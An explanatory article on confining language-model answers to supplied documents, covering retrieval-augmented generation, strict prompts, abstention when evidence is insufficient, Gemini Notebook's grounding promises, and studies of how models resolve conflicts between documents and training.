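# Making language models answer only from supplied documents, and the limits of doing so

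## Two sources of knowledge in a language model

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. When a user gives the assistant a document and asks a question about it, the answer can draw on the document or on what the model retained from the huge body of text it was trained on. Often it draws on both, and the wording doesn't show which parts came from which source.

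Many users don't mind if an answer draws on knowledge from outside the supplied documents, but someone checking what a particular contract provides does, because a plausible clause from contracts in general may be worse than no answer. Context-only grounding is designed for such cases and requires every factual claim in the answer to come from the supplied documents. This is hard to achieve because of how a model acquires facts.

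### Facts in the weights

A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in current systems, that determine its output for any given input. During training, the model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training software then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. With θ for the weights and x₁, x₂, … for the tokens, training lowers the sum of −log p_θ(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}) over the whole corpus. The words "The capital of Hungary is" tend to precede "Budapest", so weights that give "Budapest" a high probability at that point predict the corpus better. Over trillions of tokens, these adjustments produce a great deal that works like a store of facts, although nobody enters the facts directly. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights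 alone, and a closed-book answer is its answer to a question with no document supplied.

The knowledge stored in a model's weights is uneven. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, had 31 openly available models complete simple statements about capitals, official languages, athletes' sports, book authors, and company founders and headquarters. Accuracy rose with size, from 13% for the smallest model to 53% for the largest in the older Pythia family, and from 28% to 64% in the newer Qwen3 base models. Most models got the capitals right, but Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights did not get a single book's author right. Frequency in the training data explains much of this unevenness. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that accuracy tends to rise with the number of training documents relevant to a question.

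A wrong closed-book answer is weak evidence that the fact is missing, though. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, put 19,137 general-knowledge questions to a range of models and found that graders were rejecting correct answers in unexpected wordings. When they restricted the output to one recognised form of each name, the score of Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, went from 32.3% to 46.0%. (Some of that gain may come from the restriction ruling out wrong answers as well.)

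The store also ends at a date. A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing, though it is less exact than the word "cutoff" suggests. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives August 2025 as the cutoff for Claude Opus 4.5's training data and May 2025 as the cutoff for its reliable knowledge. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates when a model's answers about events start to get worse. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the estimate was September 2023, compared with a declared cutoff of July 2024 and a cutoff of September 2021 given by the model itself. Past the estimated date, the model's average score dropped from 0.72 to 0.19, yet it still answered most of the questions and refused only about a third.

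### Text in the context

The context is all the text given to the model with a request: instructions, earlier conversation, the question and any supplied documents. The weights stay fixed while the model answers, so anything that differs between requests comes in through the context. At each step, the network combines information from the earlier tokens and produces probabilities for the next one. If θ is the weights, x the question, z a document and y the answer, each token of the answer has probability p_θ(y_i | x, z, y₁, …, y_{i−1}), which is computed from both the weights and the document.

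A document and the model's parametric knowledge usually support the same answer, so nobody notices that there are two sources. When they support different answers, the case is called a knowledge conflict. Fouilhé and colleagues, repeating a 2023 experiment by Yu and colleagues, produced such conflicts by putting a false statement in the context, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asking for the capital. They also measured how strongly the network favoured each city at each layer. The gap between the two cities became clear only in the second half of the layers. The model therefore processes both sources in a single computation, with no early point at which it picks one. The answer it ends up favouring varies with the model and even with the phrasing of the question.

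Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) automates the supply of documents by fetching passages relevant to a question and placing them in the context before the model answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the method and its name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words. One network turned every passage into a vector, a list of numbers, and another did the same for the question. The system then retrieved the passages, typically five or ten, whose vectors had the largest inner product with the question's. A small language model called BART received the question joined to a passage and wrote the answer. One version of the system computed the probability of an answer y to a question x as p(y|x) ≈ Σ_z p_η(z|x) ∏_i p_θ(y_i | x, z, y₁, …, y_{i−1}), which sums the probability of the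 answer given each passage z, weighted by how relevant the retriever η rated that passage. Many later systems skip the sum and the joint training of retriever and language model, and instead paste the passages into the prompt of a ready-made model.

### Three tests for context-only grounding

RAG supplies documents but does not by itself confine the answer to them. Lewis and colleagues designed it to combine the two kinds of memory. One can test whether a system is confined to its documents with, for example, a 2020 encyclopedia entry on Kazakhstan. The entry gives the capital as Nur-Sultan, which was correct that year.

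If a model answers from the document, changing the document should change the answer. To test this, an experimenter edits the entry to say that the capital is Karaganda, a city that has never been the capital, and asks again. A document edited to support a different answer is called a counterfactual document. The edit is needed because if the document and the weights both supply "Budapest", either could have produced the answer. The experimenter also needs the closed-book answer, which the model gives without the document, to check whether the model has memorised one. In the experiments of Fouilhé and colleagues, some small models almost never gave the memorised answer when the context contradicted it. These models had no memorised answer to give, so the result doesn't show that they favoured the document over what they had memorised.

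If someone deletes the evidence, the model should abstain, which means declining to answer because the documents do not contain the answer. With the sentence about the capital gone, a context-only system has to report that the entry doesn't name one, even if the model learned the capital in training. The original RAG system did not always abstain, and its designers counted this as a merit. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it answered 11.8% of questions correctly when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, where a system that only copies spans of text would score zero. Some of these answers may have come from clues in the passages rather than from memory. But an evaluation that rewards correct answers will reward a model for answering when it should abstain.

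The answer also should not add details that are missing from the document. If the entry gives the name Nur-Sultan without explanation, and the model writes that the city is named after Nursultan Nazarbayev, the former president, the addition is true but still a violation. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) calls this a closed-domain hallucination, in which the user tells the model to use only the given text and the model makes up information that the text lacks. A model that tracks every edit to a document can still make such additions, which are probably the easiest violation to overlook because the main answer is right and the extra clause reads well.

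### Faithful answers and true answers

Faithfulness means that an answer agrees with the supplied documents, whether or not they are true, while factuality means that it agrees with the world. Kazakhstan's capital shows the difference because its name has changed repeatedly, leaving older documents out of date. It became Astana in 1998 and Nur-Sultan in March 2019. On September 17, 2022, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed a decree restoring the name Astana, according to The Astana Times' *President Tokayev Signs Decree Limiting Presidential Term*. The decree came into force two days later, when it was officially published, according to RFE/RL's *Kazakh President's Decree On Renaming Capital Comes Into Force*.

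A current model given the 2020 entry cannot be both faithful and factual if it answers with a bare name, because the entry has Nur-Sultan and the city is now called Astana. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the cutoff of Claude Fable 5 at January 2026, more than three years after the renaming, so such a model should have learned the name Astana. The answer "Nur-Sultan, as of 2020" is both faithful and factual, but the model can give it only if the document carries its date and the system passes the date on, a simple precaution that the three tests don't require. A retriever may well fetch outdated documents of this kind. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *President of Kazakhstan signs a decree appointing akim of Nur-Sultan*, a notice about the choice of a mayor, still has the old name in its title.

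The advice reverses when the document is newer than the model's training data. *DecodingTrust* (2023) records that the early GPT-4 generally lacked knowledge of events after September 2021, when Kazakhstan's capital was called Nur-Sultan. If that model receives a news report from October 2022 that calls the capital Astana, the answer faithful to the report is also the true one. Nur-Sultan is then an example of what *The Dawn After the Dark* (2024) calls outdatedness, meaning content that was correct at some point in the past but no longer is.

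The city was called Astana for two decades before 2019, so much of the text from before the cutoff presumably uses that name, and a model's weights do not simply reflect the facts as they stood at the end of training. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) mentions that LLaMA2, with a cutoff in 2022, tended to use data from years such as 2019. An old model might therefore answer "Astana" closed-book and be right by accident, so a single correct answer is weak evidence of where the answer came from.

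Developers have measured faithfulness and factuality separately. In OpenAI's internal tests in 2023, GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than its predecessor at avoiding additions to a given text, and 19 points higher at avoiding false claims about the world when given no text. The figures are dated, but the distinction is still useful. Context-only grounding is meant to make answers faithful to the documents. Those answers are factual only as far as the documents are correct and current, which someone has to ensure. Lewis and colleagues acknowledged this limit in Wikipedia, which they expected never to be entirely factual.

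### Why people want the design anyway

The simplest reason is that a model's weights stay fixed after training while facts change. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of Argentina, who were men's football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that match cannot state the result unless someone puts it in the context. Newer models have later cutoffs, but facts still change after them. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives the knowledge cutoff of Claude Opus 5 as May 2026, before the final.

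Private material, such as a firm's contracts or a hospital's patient notes, is not in the model's weights, or should not be. For questions about this material, the model's general knowledge mostly leads to plausible errors. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* adds that models also lack some public information, either because copyright law keeps it out of the training data or because it was rare in the data and the model failed to retain it.

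RAG also makes claims easier to check. Its memory is ordinary text, so a reader can trace a claim back to the passage it came from, whereas nobody can find the sentence behind a closed-book answer in the model's weights. This benefit depends on the model keeping to the documents. Citing a document for a claim that came from the weights is worse than citing nothing, because it encourages readers to trust the claim on the strength of a document that wasn't its source.

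The same property makes errors easy to correct. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 offices, such as the presidency of Peru, whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each one. Using the 2016 Wikipedia, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly; using the 2018 Wikipedia, it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the Wikipedia and the leaders came from different years, the figures were 12% and 4%. Lewis and colleagues had changed only the documents, not the weights. Changing the weights requires further training, which is expensive. It can also damage what the model already knew, as Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Meets Brain*.

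Some researchers do not want documents to prevail in every case. Fouilhé and colleagues note that a model should also withstand prompt injection, where an attacker plants text in the context. A system that takes all its facts from the context will take planted ones too. Retrieval also requires storage and computing time. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) gives this as a reason to train an added memory module to reproduce the predictions a model makes with retrieved passages in its context, so that later questions need no retrieval.

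### Why the weights cannot be switched off

A language model needs its weights even to answer from a supplied document, so removing them to stop it answering from memory would also stop it answering from the document. Without θ, the formula above gives no probabilities and therefore no answer. The weights that hold "Budapest" also hold English grammar, the meaning of "capital" and the ability to find the relevant sentence in a page of text. Liang and colleagues likewise describe parametric memory as the basis of a model's generalisation and reasoning as well as the place where its facts are stored.

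The boundary between reading and recall is unclear. Suppose the 2020 entry never uses the word "capital" and only mentions that parliament and the ministries sit in Nur-Sultan. Most readers would accept "Nur-Sultan" as an answer drawn from the document. But that answer relies on the general belief that a country's government sits in its capital, which is false for the Netherlands, where the government sits in The Hague and the capital is Amsterdam. Context-only grounding, read strictly, forbids this inference. Anyone who reads it loosely enough to permit the inference must then explain which other background beliefs are permitted.

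Lewis and colleagues observed a model using both retrieved text and its own memory to write a single book title. Their system wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway from retrieved passages, and they used a version that shows how much weight each passage carries at each word. The passage containing *The Sun Also Rises* dominated when the model produced "Sun". The weights then levelled out, which suggests that the model didn't need a document for the rest of the title. BART on its own completed the title from memory when given only "The Sun".

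Telling a model to forget facts doesn't remove them from θ either. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reproduces a 2025 prompt by Gao and colleagues that tells a model its memory ends on the last day of a chosen year and it must assume it never learned anything later. Such an instruction only adds text to the context, though it may well shift the probabilities.

The two sources can be partly separated if the separation starts early enough. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced most names of people, places and organisations with placeholders before training small models. The models lost almost all closed-book recall, but their ability to answer from a supplied text held up or improved. The method works on facts attached to names, so a general belief with no name in it, such as where ministries are usually located, would presumably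 survive.

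## Prompts and retrieval pipelines that confine the answer

The cheapest way to confine a model to supplied documents does not require changing its weights. Developers choose what goes into the context, write strict instructions, and decide what the system returns when the documents don't contain enough to answer the question. This works even with commercial models whose weights outsiders cannot change, but the model may not follow the instructions.

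### The steps of a strict pipeline

A question from *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) can illustrate each step. The "Page Not Found" error supposedly gets its code, 404, from the room that held a central database of error messages. Which famous laboratory was the room in?

The retriever first selects passages to send to the model. Sending more of them raises the chance that one contains the answer, but *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (Wang, Ma and Kumar, 2025) found that longer contexts also bring in irrelevant text that makes answers worse. The extra text may also add little evidence. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that raising the limit on context length from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens hardly changed the share of questions with enough evidence in three sets of questions.

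A model then judges whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question. A passage explaining that a 404 error can come from a mistyped address or a moved page is highly relevant but doesn't name a laboratory, while one that places room 404 at CERN does. If the passages aren't enough, the program can return a refusal without calling the model that writes the answers, so the refusal doesn't depend on that model following instructions.

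If the retrieved passages are enough to answer the question, the program sends them to the model with the question and an instruction to use nothing else. The instruction can also require a quotation or citation for each claim. Ordinary software can expose invented quotations by checking that the quoted words occur in the passage. Checking whether a genuine quotation supports the claim is harder and requires a separate review of the finished answer.

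The instruction also includes a set refusal phrase that the model must return if it finds no support in the documents. Software can detect this phrase, and researchers can count it, more easily than a freely worded apology.

For the question about room 404, this pipeline should return "CERN" with a quotation. The story of the room is widely regarded as a myth, but the pipeline never checks whether the passage is true.

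### Three ways to word the instruction

Some prompts forbid the model to use prior knowledge. Hovagimian (2026), in *Evolve*, instructed a small model to suppress what it learned in training, and treated any claim the documents did not support as an error, even if it was true. Other prompts specify the only sources the model may use. Joren and colleagues asked for an answer "using only the provided search results". An extraction-only prompt is narrower still, because the model has to copy its answer from a document. Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*, used one that also required the reply "NO-RES" if no document contained the answer.

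An extraction-only prompt restricts the words of an answer more than the reasoning behind it. A model can infer Kazakhstan's capital from the location of its ministries, copy the city's name from the supplied document, and still comply with the prompt. Such a prompt also rules out some answers that the documents fully support, such as the number of years between two dates.

Hovagimian, Joren and Cuconasu used different models and questions, so their results can't be used to rank the three wordings. Within their own studies, Hovagimian compared a strict prompt with a permissive one, and Cuconasu and colleagues tested their prompt with and without the refusal clause, and with and without a demand for proof. Some other suggestions, such as asking the model to name what the documents lack, come from practitioners rather than from a controlled comparison. Wording can also affect which source the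 model follows in a knowledge conflict.

Cuconasu and colleagues mainly compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with instruct models, which have had further training to follow instructions and suit human preferences. They used small models from 2023 and 2024, with at most 8 billion weights, so the figures are dated. The base models scored about 20% higher on average. For Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the gap was about 18 percentage points.

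One question was who played the Penguin in the *Batman* television series. The base model correctly answered Burgess Meredith, whose name was in the first document. The instruct model answered Danny DeVito, whom the same document mentions in connection with the film *Batman Returns*.

The base models were worse at staying within the documents, though. With Llama 2 7B, the base model seldom returned NO-RES and often gave a correct answer that was in none of the documents, presumably from memory. The instruct version refused more often, but with one document in the context, it refused in only 30% of the cases where it should have. Refusals became rarer as Cuconasu and colleagues added documents.

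The base models therefore gained accuracy by doing what the prompt prohibited. When Cuconasu and colleagues removed the refusal clause, the base models still led, but they also still drew on memory more often, so this test doesn't show that they read the documents better. Formatting may also account for some of the gap. The instruct models wrote long replies when used with their developers' recommended chat template, and on Natural Questions the experimenters cut every reply off at 15 tokens.

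Asking for proof raised the base Llama 2 model's average accuracy on Natural Questions from 28.4% to 31.9% but left its accuracy on TriviaQA almost unchanged. That prompt also included a worked example and allowed replies of up to 200 tokens, and either could explain the gain.

### When the passages fall short

Joren and colleagues define passages as sufficient context for a question if and only if there is an answer to the question that is plausible given the information in the passages. A running system can apply this test because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. For the same reason, a passage containing a false answer can be sufficient.

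Passages are insufficient if they are inconclusive or contradict each other. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Joren and colleagues accept the context as sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Ruling out Texas requires geographical knowledge that neither sentence provides, so their definition allows a little background knowledge.

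In one test, people labelled 115 questions according to whether the accompanying passages contained enough information to answer them. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, agreed with the labels in 93% of cases when the prompt included one worked example, and in 87% without it. If a pipeline uses a model to make this judgement and it wrongly accepts the passages, the answering model has to write without enough evidence. If it wrongly rejects them, the user gets a needless refusal.

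Joren and colleagues also tested how five models answered these questions. The passages were sufficient for 63 questions and insufficient for 52.

| Model | Wrong with sufficient passages | Wrong with insufficient passages | Abstained with insufficient passages | Correct with insufficient passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% | 23.1% |
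| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% | 9.6% |

Every model gave more wrong answers when the passages were insufficient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the largest rise, from 3.2% to 36.5%. With so few questions, the small rises for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash could be due to chance. All five models date from 2024, and current ones may abstain more reliably.

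The main prompt in the study restricted the model to the search results but included no wording for a refusal, which may have encouraged guessing. Adding such wording is not enough by itself. In a separate test, Joren and colleagues instructed Mistral 7B, a small open model, to reply "I don't know" if it was uncertain. On MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require combining two to four facts, it still answered 59.4% of questions wrongly and abstained on only 11.8%.

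Retrieval can make models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 100% to 18.6%. Much of this drop is expected, since a model with the right passage should answer. But abstentions also turn into wrong answers. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, an open Google model, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because the first appears to cover a whole set of questions and the second only those with poor passages, which may be harder. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may make a model more confident, but they did not test this explanation.

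Models also gave correct answers that the passages did not support. On the standard question sets, the larger models answered correctly in 35–62% of cases where the judge had found the context insufficient. One question asked which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the series *Married... with Children*. The passages listed actresses but not their roles in the series, so the model had to supply the role from its training. Other correct answers may have been guesses at yes-or-no questions, but Joren and colleagues think that most came from information learned in training.

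They count these answers as successes because they want a model to combine the passages with its own knowledge. So they reject the simple rule of refusing whenever the judge finds the context insufficient, which would discard these correct answers. Under context-only grounding, however, the answers are violations, and the rule is the right one.

Joren and colleagues instead propose a softer rule called selective generation. The model estimates the probability c that its answer is correct, and the judge supplies s, which is 1 for sufficient context and 0 otherwise. A logistic regression then estimates the risk of a wrong answer as σ(w₀ + w₁c + w₂s), where σ converts the sum into a probability and the weights w are fitted to earlier examples. The system abstains if the risk is above a threshold that the operator chooses. Adding s improved accuracy on the answered questions by up to about 10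 percentage points over using c alone, though it made no difference for Gemma on MuSiQue. The rule reduces errors but doesn't confine the answer to the documents, because a confident model can still answer without their support.

A newer Google system responds to insufficient passages by searching again. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a doctor who asks about a patient's discharge medicines, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds the medicines and the diet. A component called the Sufficient Context Agent compares the request with the passages and a draft answer, detects that allergy information is missing, and requests a search for terms such as "rashes". The system writes the final answer only after this component finds the evidence complete.

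Rashtchian and Juan report accuracy gains of up to 34% over standard RAG. When the system also had to choose among four document collections, it answered 90.1% of questions correctly. These are Google's own figures. They count correct answers, so they do not measure how often the system refuses when no document contains the answer.

### Evolve's strict and permissive modes

Hovagimian, an independent researcher, built Evolve from Qwen 3.5 2B, a model small enough to run on consumer hardware, and a store of encyclopedia-style articles. If no stored article is close enough to a question, a larger "teacher" model writes one. The prompt then either tells the small model to answer only from the articles ("suppress" mode) or lets it also fill gaps from its own knowledge ("augment" mode). Both modes received the same articles for each question, so the comparison isolates the effect of the prompt.

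The strict and permissive modes scored almost the same on factual questions. On 250 questions that Hovagimian compiled, most of them on specialist facts, the small model alone scored 33.0%. With Evolve, starting from an empty store, it scored 84.0% in strict mode and 85.6% in permissive mode. The strict and permissive scores were 60.2% and 60.0% on a sample from Natural Questions, and 82.4% and 83.4% on one from TriviaQA. Results vary by about two points from run to run, so none of these differences between the modes is reliable.

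The difference was larger on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects on which the small model scored 70.4% by itself. Strict mode lowered this to 66.8% and permissive mode to 68.4%. In a second run, with the articles from the first already in the store, strict mode scored 65.2% and permissive mode 68.8%, a difference of nine questions out of 250.

Hovagimian takes the drop in strict mode as evidence that the suppression works, because a model that still used its memory would have kept its score. But the score also fell in permissive mode, so the articles may have interfered with the model's answers even when it was allowed to use its memory. The near-equal scores on factual questions could come from a model that follows both prompts or from one that responds to them in much the same way. Counterfactual documents could separate these possibilities, but Hovagimian did not use any.

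It is also unclear whether the errors came from misreading the article or from the model's memory. In strict mode, 36 of the small model's 250 answers misstated a fact that was in the article. One had the United States giving the Statue of Liberty to France, which is clearly a misreading. Another gave the depth of a sea on Titan as 160 metres, while the article gave about 200 metres. Hovagimian treats this as a misreading too, though the figure could have come from the model's memory.

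The strict mode also has gaps by design. It applies only to questions that the small model classifies as factual. Conversation, arithmetic and coding requests go straight to the model without articles. Evolve lists its references on one line at the end of the answer, so a reader cannot see which article supports which claim. It has no refusal step because the teacher writes an article whenever one is missing.

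Those articles come from the teacher's parametric knowledge, so an Evolve answer can be faithful to its source article even when that article is a larger model's closed-book answer. Anyone who needs answers from a particular set of documents would have to fill the store with those documents and have the system refuse instead of consulting the teacher.

### What Google promises for Gemini Notebook

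Gemini Notebook is probably the best-known product of this kind. Google introduced it in 2023 as Project Tailwind, later called it NotebookLM, and renamed it Gemini Notebook on July 16, 2026. Woodward (2026), in *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*, says it has more than 30 million users. A user collects sources such as PDFs, web pages and videos in a notebook and asks questions about them.

The plainest promise is in Google's help page *Use chat in Gemini Notebook*, which states that chat responses "only use data from your sources". The answers include citations that link to the quoted text. Google also warns that Gemini Notebook may reply that it can't answer a creative request, such as rewriting the end of a short story. Google (2026) used equally strong wording in April, when it promised students who ask questions in Google Classroom answers "based strictly on their class content". Google's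 *Learn about Gemini Notebook* uses the looser phrase "grounded information based on your sources", which could also describe an answer with some additions from the model's memory.

According to Google's *Frequently asked questions*, written under the system's old name, the system uses the conversation history as well as the supplied documents to generate responses. A claim the user typed earlier, or an unsupported claim from an earlier answer, could therefore reappear. If a source is very short, the citation refers to the whole document, so the reader has to find the relevant sentence.

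Users of the product originally supplied the sources themselves. According to Google's *Add or discover new sources for your notebook*, they can now also search the web or Google Drive for sources from inside the product. This is compatible with the promise, because the pages a search brings in become sources in the notebook, but it makes the promise less valuable to a user who hasn't read them. Google's *Gemini Notebook* (2026) advertises an assistant "grounded in the information you trust", and a user has no particular reason to trust a web page that a search has just added.

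The promise also doesn't cover every place a notebook can be used. Notebooks now sync with the general Gemini app, and Thurrott's *Google Brings Notebooks to Gemini* reports that the app uses their contents alongside web search and its own tools. Gemini Notebook can therefore answer a question from the files alone, while the Gemini app can mix in other material when answering the same question about the same files.

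## What models do when a document contradicts their training

A strict instruction to answer only from the supplied document matters most when the document contradicts what the model learned in training. To see whether a model answers from its training or from the document, researchers ask each question first without a document and then with one that gives a false answer.

### Counting the answers

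The second reply can repeat the trained answer, give the document's answer or give some third answer. Many studies reduce these counts to a memorisation ratio,

M = p_trained / (p_trained + p_document),

where p_trained and p_document are the shares of replies that give each answer. A ratio of 10% means that nine replies followed the document for every one that repeated the trained answer. The formula ignores third answers, so a model that often invents something else can still have a low ratio, although context-only grounding counts those replies as failures too.

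In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) tested T5, a family of Google models that they had trained further to answer questions from a retrieved passage. They kept the questions a model answered correctly from the original passage, then replaced every mention of the answer with another name, date or number, usually of the same type. In one edited passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

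Models trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the swapped-in answer more than half the time. They repeated the original answer in up to 20% of cases, while models trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, did so in up to 75%. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) summarises the result as models ignoring the document about 47% of the time.

That figure varied widely with the questions and the size of the model. One of the Natural Questions models had a memorisation ratio of 29.5% on questions from its own training set, but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had never appeared there. On familiar answers, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest T5 model to at least 50% for the largest, which has 11 billion weights. Training probably encouraged the models to rely on memory, because the retrieved passages sometimes lacked the answer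 and the model had to produce it anyway. When Longpre and colleagues trained on passages that always contained the answer, the model relied on memory much less.

*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported a seemingly opposite result. It tested ChatGPT on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about people, places and creative works. When ChatGPT was given two passages that contradicted its trained answer, its memorisation ratio was 3.7%, meaning it followed the passages about 96% of the time.

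### Swapped names and rewritten passages

Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to how the earlier work produced its counterfactual documents. Swapping a name leaves the rest of the passage pointing to the original answer. In their example, the edited text says that London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." People who checked the swaps made by Longpre and colleagues found 84% of them grammatical, but a grammatical sentence can still conflict with the rest of the passage.

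To avoid such clashes, Xie and colleagues had the model give its closed-book answer and a paragraph of background supporting it. They then chose a rival answer and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting that one. A separate model checked that each passage supported its answer. They also dropped any question on which the model changed its answer after seeing its own background paragraph, since its memory of that fact was not firm. Finally, the model chose between its closed-book answer, the rival answer and "uncertain".

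They tested name swaps and rewritten passages on the same models and questions, so this comparison is more informative than the one between the 47% and the 96%. The models often kept their trained answers when given name swaps, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, but mostly switched when given rewritten passages. Fouilhé and colleagues replaced a bare false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens, and all 31 of their models became more likely to give the answer in the context. The probability of that answer rose by a median of 19 percentage points, with gains ranging from 1 to 57.

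The model could be responding to the new arguments in a rewritten passage as well as to its coherence. For example, one passage that says Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France cites the French government's website and places the royal palace in the city.

Many of the rewritten passages were also true. ChatGPT's closed-book answers were wrong for 44.4% of the PopQA questions, and in those cases the passage supported the correct answer. For example, ChatGPT had named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, and the passage gave the correct name, Otto Preminger. The 96% therefore includes cases where a model replaced a wrong answer with the correct one.

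ChatGPT was also one of the more compliant models. GPT-4's ratio under the same conditions was 8.9% and PaLM 2's was 15.8%. The small open model Vicuna-7B had a ratio of 44.9% on StrategyQA, whose true-or-false questions require several steps of reasoning.

### One false sentence and five recent models

Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, argues that published findings conflict because the literature mixes three situations. A model that sees a single document responds mainly to the document's quality. If the model's own answer is already in the context, the model's certainty about the fact matters more. An instruction that names the source to use can override both influences.

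The experiment used 450 PopQA questions, split into three equal groups by how often people viewed the Wikipedia page of the question's subject. Views ranged from 27 to 492,490 a month. Each question came with one false sentence, such as one naming David Nutter as the director of a little-known film by Gus Trikonis.

Some prompts contained only the false sentence and the question. Others also included, in the same message, a reminder of the model's closed-book answer. In a two-turn version, the question and the model's answer came first, followed by a message saying that a new source disagreed and giving the false sentence. The table shows the share of replies that adopted the false answer. Its last two columns break down the two-turn results by how well known the subject was.

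| Model | False sentence alone | With a reminder | Two-turn version | Two-turn, least-read subjects | Two-turn, most-read subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

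Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from near-total compliance to 85.1% once it had committed to an answer. Jeripity Venkata suggests that a reminder had less effect on the commercial models because they treat it as the user's claim rather than their own earlier statement. But the two-turn prompt, unlike the bare sentence, also mentions a disagreement, so the design can't separate the effect of mentioning it from the effect of commitment.

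Despite its low score, DeepSeek kept its trained answer in only about a fifth of its replies in the two-turn version. Another 25.5% gave neither answer.

Popularity made a large difference for every model except Gemini. Jeripity Venkata fitted a logistic regression in which the log-odds of following the false sentence are α + β log(v + 1), where v is the number of monthly page views. The estimates of β ran from −0.38 to −0.50, so each increase of one in the logarithm cut the odds by 31–40%. Gemini's estimate was the least certain, and the effect was no longer significant when replies that gave neither answer were counted as a separate category. How often editors had revised the subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, had no measurable effect. That may be because PopQA consists mostly of facts that don't change, such as who directed a film. The result could be different for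 facts that do change, such as the name of Kazakhstan's capital.

With a reminder, Llama followed the false sentence in 83.0% of cases where its closed-book answer had been wrong, but in 56.6% of cases where that answer had been correct. Some false sentences were also absurd. In one, an Assyrian king from around 1800 BCE was the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Xie and colleagues had tried to remove this kind of clash.

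The instruction had the largest effect. On 100 of the questions, when the models were told to answer only from the document and use no prior knowledge, all five adopted the false answer every time. When they were shown the same sentence but warned that it might contain errors and asked for their own knowledge, the rate fell to 6.1% for GPT-5.5, 7.6% for Claude and 11.8% for Gemini, but only to 50.6% for Llama and 70.8% for DeepSeek. Gemini's steady compliance in the table is therefore a default that an instruction can change.

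This is encouraging for someone building a context-only system, because the strict wording worked and getting the models to ignore the document was harder. Jeripity Venkata cites another example of that difficulty from Sun and colleagues (2025). When GPT-5.2 was supposed to answer from its own knowledge, a highly plausible contradicting text cut its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%.

The results call for some caution because the study is a single-author preprint and each document was only one sentence long. A program scored the replies by matching strings of at least six characters, so it could miss short surnames. The models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly without a document, so the false sentence often displaced a wrong answer or a guess. The write-up also has inconsistencies, such as giving GPT-5.5's two-turn rate for well-known facts as 71.0% in the results but 94.6% in the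 discussion, which is actually the rate for obscure facts.

The experiment also did not compare coherent passages with incoherent ones, so the proposed explanation for the difference between the 47% and the 96% still depends on the earlier studies, mainly on the comparison by Xie and colleagues within the same models.

### Text that has nothing to do with the question

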